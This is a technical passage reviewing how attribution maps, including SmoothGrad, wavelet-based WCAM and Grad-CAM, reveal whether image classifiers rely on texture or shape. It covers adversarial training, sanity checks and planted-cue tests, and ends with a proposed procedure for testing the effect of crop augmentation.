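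A BagNet's attribution map can reflect texture or local shape, but not global shape. Using smaller patches limits the local shape available to the model but lowers its accuracy. The map also explains only the BagNet's decisions. Training BagNets with and without tight crops would show how cropping changes their use of local evidence, but not whether it makes a ResNet-50 rely less on an object's whole outline, because a BagNet never uses that outline.

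### Contours in the maps of adversarially trained networks

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared attribution maps from networks with and without adversarial training, then checked their interpretation of the maps by altering the images. On each of three datasets, they trained 11 versions of an 18-layer ResNet, nine of them adversarially.

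Their maps come from SmoothGrad, which measures how much the class score $S_c$ responds to each pixel. A single gradient tends to look noisy, so SmoothGrad adds random noise $g_i$ to the picture $n$ times and averages the gradients:

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S_c(x+g_i)}{\partial x}$$

With $n = 100$, the ordinary networks' maps were still noisy, while those of the adversarially trained networks were sparse and followed object contours, even after style transfer had replaced the texture.

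Zhang and Zhu then measured accuracy on stylised pictures, counting only those that each network had classified correctly before stylisation. They included an undertrained ordinary network because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and a less accurate network might respond differently for that reason alone. The attack strengths in the table are the largest change to any pixel, out of 255 brightness levels:

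| Training of ResNet-18 | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, stylised | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, stylised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83% | 17% | 72% | 7% |
| Ordinary, undertrained | 69% | 10% | 60% | 7% |
| Adversarial, 1 level | 79% | 22% | 69% | 18% |
| Adversarial, 8 levels | 66% | 20% | 54% | 19% |

The undertrained network did no better than the ordinary one on stylised pictures, so low clean accuracy doesn't explain the advantage of adversarial training. Adversarial training with changes of a single brightness level produced most of that advantage.

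Another test pushed every pixel towards black or white. With brightness $v$ between 0 and 1 and saturation level $p$, the new brightness is

$$v' = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(2v-1)\,\lvert 2v-1\rvert^{2/p}$$

At $p=2$ the image is unchanged. At $p=1024$, a brightness of 0.6 becomes 0.998 and one of 0.4 becomes 0.002, which removes most texture but keeps most contours. The adversarially trained networks were more robust to this change than the ordinary ones, but did worse in most of the patch-shuffling tests, which break up shape. On Caltech-256 images filtered to keep only low frequencies, an adversarially trained network kept 71% of its correct answers and the ordinary network kept 16%. With only high frequencies, the figures were 4% and 17%.

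The maps and the accuracy tests both indicate that adversarial training reduces the use of fine texture. It is less clear that the networks became better at shape, because networks with strong adversarial training did poorly in Kim and colleagues' test with isolated shapes. A map that follows contours shows that a network is sensitive to edges, but the network can use edges without combining them into an outline.

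The sparse maps may also follow quite directly from the training objective. For a small attack that changes each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, the worst-case loss is approximately

$$\max_{\lvert\delta_j\rvert\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon\sum_j\left\lvert\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}\right\rvert$$

Adversarial training therefore penalises the gradient at every pixel, much as noise does in Bishop's analysis. Penalties on absolute values tend to push many small entries to zero. Zhang and Zhu used the logarithm of the class probability as $S_c$, which for the correct class is the negative of the loss. The training therefore suppresses the gradients that the maps display, so one would expect cleaner maps whether or not the classifier came to rely more on shape. This makes the maps weaker evidence of shape use than the accuracy tests.

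Zhang and Zhu also warn that the result may depend heavily on the kind of attack. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) studies the same question on ImageNet, which Zhang and Zhu used only for the starting weights of their models on two of their datasets.

### Attribution by scale

An image's texture is often in its fine detail and its overall shape in its coarse structure, so an attribution map that separates the two by size should be more informative than one that shows only locations. A wavelet transform makes such a map possible because it records both the size and the position of each detail.

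The simplest wavelet transform replaces each pair of neighboring pixels with their average and a detail, which is the first pixel minus that average. For a row of four pixels with values 12, 8, 3 and 1, the averages are 10 and 2, and the fine details are 2 and 1. Repeating the step on the averages gives an overall average of 6 and a coarse detail of 4. If the first two pixels are fur and the last two are background, the fine details describe the surfaces, and the coarse detail describes the boundary between animal and background. Reversing the steps recovers the original row exactly.

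Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision*, used this transform for attribution. Their method, WCAM, places a 28-by-28 grid over the transformed picture, weakens random combinations of cells, turns the result back into a picture and runs the network on it. To score cell $k$, it compares pairs of pictures that differ only in how much of that cell remains:

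$$\hat S_{T_k} = \frac{1}{2N\hat V}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[f(A_j) - f\big(C_j^{(k)}\big)\Big]^2$$

Here $f$ is the network's output, $A_j$ is one of $N$ altered pictures, $C_j^{(k)}$ is the same picture with a different setting for cell $k$, and $\hat V$ is the variance of the output over all the altered pictures. The score is high if changing the cell often changes the answer, alone or in combination with other cells. The method is slow because, with 784 cells, it needs $786N$ runs of the network for one photograph.

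In a photograph of a fox, an ordinary attribution map highlighted an ear and a hind leg. WCAM divided the evidence from the ear into details of 1 to 2 pixels, which Kasmi and colleagues interpret as fur, and details of 2 to 4 pixels, which they interpret as the ear's shape. For the leg, only details of 4 to 8 pixels mattered, which they interpret as its overall form. Separating the evidence by scale comes much closer to distinguishing texture from shape than highlighting the ear alone does.

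Kasmi and colleagues go further and say that the method can show whether a network relies more on textures or shapes. It can do so only to the extent that textures and shapes differ in size. A zebra's stripes may be 8 pixels wide and still form a texture, while a whisker one pixel wide does not. Sharp outlines also contain fine detail, so the map of a strongly shape-biased network might well show a lot of fine-scale evidence.

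The scale maps do agree with other evidence about robust networks. WCAM gave coarse scales more weight in adversarially trained networks, and in others trained for robustness, than in ordinary ones. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, found the same with a faster method that takes the gradient with respect to the wavelet values $z$ instead of the pixels:

$$\gamma(z) = \left\lvert\frac{\partial f_c\big(\mathcal{W}^{-1}(z)\big)}{\partial z}\right\rvert$$

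$\mathcal{W}^{-1}$ turns the wavelet values back into a picture. A variant of the method adds up the gradients as the picture fades in from a blank starting point. Its results, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet explanations, showed that an ordinary ResNet relied more on fine scales than three adversarially trained ResNets did. They agree with Zhang and Zhu's results on filtered pictures, which did not involve attribution.

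The fading-in variant also did well on a faithfulness test with an EfficientNet and 1,000 ImageNet images. The test combines deletion with its reverse, insertion, which restores the highest-scoring features first. The wavelet method scored 0.447 for insertion and 0.049 for deletion, where lower is better, while Grad-CAM scored 0.364 and 0.303.

WCAM's result was more modest on a related test, which measured how well the importance of removed features correlated with the fall in predicted probability. For a ResNet-50 and 100 images, the correlation was 0.191, compared with 0.112 for the best of the other methods. It fell to −0.037 when Kasmi and colleagues merged the scales into an ordinary spatial map, so WCAM's advantage came entirely from the scales, perhaps because removing a few coarse components damages a large part of the picture at once.

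### Solar panels with and without extra augmentation

The closest use of scale maps to the question of augmentation is in Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Reliably Improve the Robustness to Image Acquisition of Remote Sensing*. They trained ResNet-50s to detect solar panels in aerial photographs from Google and tested them on photographs of the same roofs from IGN, the French mapping agency. The change of camera and processing was enough to ruin an ordinary network, whose F1 score fell from 0.98 to between 0.44 and 0.46. (F1 combines missed panels and false alarms in one number between 0 and 1.)

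They then added augmentations. One was a fixed blur that removes details smaller than about 20 centimetres on the ground. Another applied the blur and also set a random 20% of the wavelet values at chosen scales to zero. The results on the IGN photographs were:

| Training | F1 score | Panels found | Empty roofs correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google photographs, no extra augmentation | 0.44 | 30% | 96% |
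| AutoAugment | 0.46 | 31% | 96% |
| AugMix | 0.48 | 33% | 96% |
| RandAugment | 0.51 | 37% | 94% |
| Blur | 0.74 | 98% | 49% |
| Blur and wavelet changes | 0.58 | 47% | 87% |
| Trained on IGN photographs | 0.88 | 96% | 82% |

Blur gave the best F1 score of the augmentations, but with it the network detected panels on half of the roofs that had none. The combined method was a better compromise. In the example maps, it relied on coarser scales than the other methods, as Kasmi and colleagues had intended.

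This experiment does compare augmentations using maps that separate scales, but the comparison is limited. Even the network without extra augmentation was trained with random crops and rotations, so the experiment does not test the effect of cropping. The comparison of scales also relies on example maps rather than an average over many pictures. A solar panel is an awkward object for telling texture from shape by scale, because its grid of cells is a repeating texture at a fairly coarse scale. In one case, the network relied on that grid at the 4 to 8 pixel scale and stopped recognizing the panel when the grid was no longer visible.

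In their later solar-panel paper, Kasmi and colleagues tested whether changes in the scale maps track changes in the network's predictions. For pairs of photographs of the same roof, the distance between the two sets of scale scores correlated at only 0.18 with the change in predicted probability (p = 0.19). This correlation is too uncertain to support their claim that the maps consistently capture the change in behaviour. The p-value implies a sample of only about 55 pairs, so the test could easily have missed a modest relationship. Across 4,321 pairs, the similarity of the two photographs' coarse structure, measured without any attribution, correlated at −0.41 with the change in prediction.

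### Maps that ignore the network

An attribution map can look convincing yet contain almost no information about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a network's weights with random numbers and, separately, training a network on random labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a lot in both cases. They found that some methods were independent of both the model and the data, and compared these to an edge detector, which needs neither a model nor training data. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that only two of the methods passed fully. Many methods still gave sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero when the network had been trained on random labels and could do no better than guess.

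These checks matter more for shape than for most questions, because a method that only detects edges will produce a map full of contours, which a careless reader will take as evidence that the network uses shape. Zhang and Zhu chose their methods with these checks in mind. Their maps also differed between networks on the same pictures, which could not happen if the methods only detected edges.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that guided backpropagation failed both checks, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Much of the gap that Won and colleagues found between ordinary and CutMix-trained networks came from using guided backpropagation. The results of Dorneles and colleagues may have the same problem. They describe the last step of Grad-CAM as multiplying the map by guided backpropagation, but say elsewhere that they used the default algorithm,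 which has no such step.

The object-detector paper describes later work that criticizes these checks, arguing that the outcome depends on the data. In that work, guided backpropagation passed a modified test with several objects in each picture. In any case, passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still be wrong about what the network uses.

### Planted cues

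A stricter test plants a cue that the network has to use, then checks whether the map highlights it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, did this with photographs of similar bird species. They gave each photograph one of two labels at random, so the bird no longer predicted the label. They then altered part of every photograph in one of the two label groups by blurring it, changing its brightness or hue, or adding noise or a watermark. A network that labels nearly all test photographs correctly must be using the alteration.

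Close to 100% of the attribution should then fall inside the region that the alteration can affect. This share is calculated much like Won and colleagues' energy share. Of 100 networks, 70 reached at least 95% accuracy. Five attribution methods, including SHAP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, were tested on those 70, and none was consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the picture, where a random map would put 40%.

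The share should also have risen during training as the networks came to depend on the alteration. It rose clearly only for SHAP with watermarks. The trend was slight or noisy for the other combinations, so changes in a map during training do not reliably indicate changes in what the network uses.

These questions were about location, which is all a heat map is meant to show. Telling texture from shape within the same region is harder. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first train networks that are certain to use a known feature, then check that their attribution method finds it.

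Attribution maps are even less useful to someone who doesn't know which cue to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues also trained networks to rely on planted cues. They tested three types of explanation: attribution maps, scores for human-chosen concepts, and rankings of influential training pictures. None was effective when the user did not know the cue in advance, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps could also suggest that a network depended on a false cue when it didn't. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in its title that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

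Someone testing for texture reliance at least knows the cue in advance. But a slight change in surface statistics is more like a blurred background than a watermark, so the weaker results for blurred backgrounds are probably more relevant.

### When augmentation upsets the map

An augmentation can also change a map by interfering with the attribution method. In *Sampling Matters in Explanations*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025) further trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on pictures with added noise and random changes in brightness, and its SmoothGrad maps got visibly worse. They think this is because SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of a picture, and the network had learned to ignore the noise.

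The evidence is a single set of example maps, and Luo and colleagues leave a fuller analysis for later. The extra training was also short, at 5,000 batches of eight pictures, or about 3% of ImageNet. Training another copy of the network for the same time without augmentation would show how much of the damage comes from the extra training itself. By contrast, Zhang and Zhu found that adversarial training, which also alters pixels slightly, made SmoothGrad maps cleaner.

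If the effect is real, it makes SmoothGrad maps harder to interpret in studies of texture. In experiments by Hermann and colleagues, noise raised shape bias more than any other single augmentation. A noise-trained network's SmoothGrad map could therefore change both because of this effect and because the network relies more on shape, and the map alone would not separate the two causes. Using a second attribution method that doesn't add noise would be a simple precaution.

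### A procedure for testing a shift towards texture

The procedure below combines ideas from these studies and is not an established protocol. It uses attribution maps to suggest which parts of an image matter, then tests the suggestion by altering the images and measuring accuracy. The example is the effect of tight random crops, but the same steps would work for other augmentations.

1. Train matched networks. Use one architecture, the same photographs and the same number of training steps, and change only the minimum crop area, say 8% for one group and 64% for the other. Train at least five networks per group with different seeds. Then compare maps within each group as well as between groups. If two tight-crop networks differ from each other as much as they differ from a mild-crop network, the maps show no effect of cropping.

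2. Do a dry run of the attribution method. Train one network on pictures where only texture predicts the label and another where only shape does. Cue-conflict images can serve for both, with the label taken from the texture in one case and the shape in the other. A method that gives these two networks similar maps is no use for the main comparison. It should also fail to produce a sensible map when the weights are random.

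3. Make maps of cue-conflict images for both classes. For a cat with elephant skin, this means one map for "cat" and one for "elephant". ImageNet has several classes of each, so combine their scores before taking the gradient:

$$y^{\text{cat}} = \log\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{cats}} e^{y^c}$$

The gradient of $y^{\text{cat}} - y^{\text{elephant}}$ then gives a signed map of which parts of the image favour the shape class (cat) over the texture class (elephant). One can measure how much of each map lies near the outline, inside the object and in the background. Grad-CAM is too coarse for this on most networks, so a pixel-level or wavelet method is more suitable. Using silhouettes filled with texture also helps, because style transfer covers the background with the texture too.

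4. Remove each cue from ordinary photographs. Smooth the texture in the regions that the maps highlight, and in separate copies warp the outline there without smoothing it. Apply the same changes to random regions of equal size. If the highlighted regions matter no more than the random ones, the maps are not a reliable guide. Repeat the test at several strengths and with more than one way of removing each cue, because the disagreement between Burgert and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues shows how much the method can affect the ranking.

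5. Compare the losses between the two groups of networks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that smoothing costs the tight-crop networks 20 points of accuracy and the mild-crop networks 12, while warping costs them 15 and 21. If networks within a group typically differ by 2 points, gaps of 8 and 6 points are too large to put down to chance, and together they indicate a shift in reliance from shape to texture. If both changes had cost the tight-crop networks more, those networks might simply be more fragile. Where the maps and the losses disagree, the losses deserve more weight, since they come from changes in the network's actual answers.
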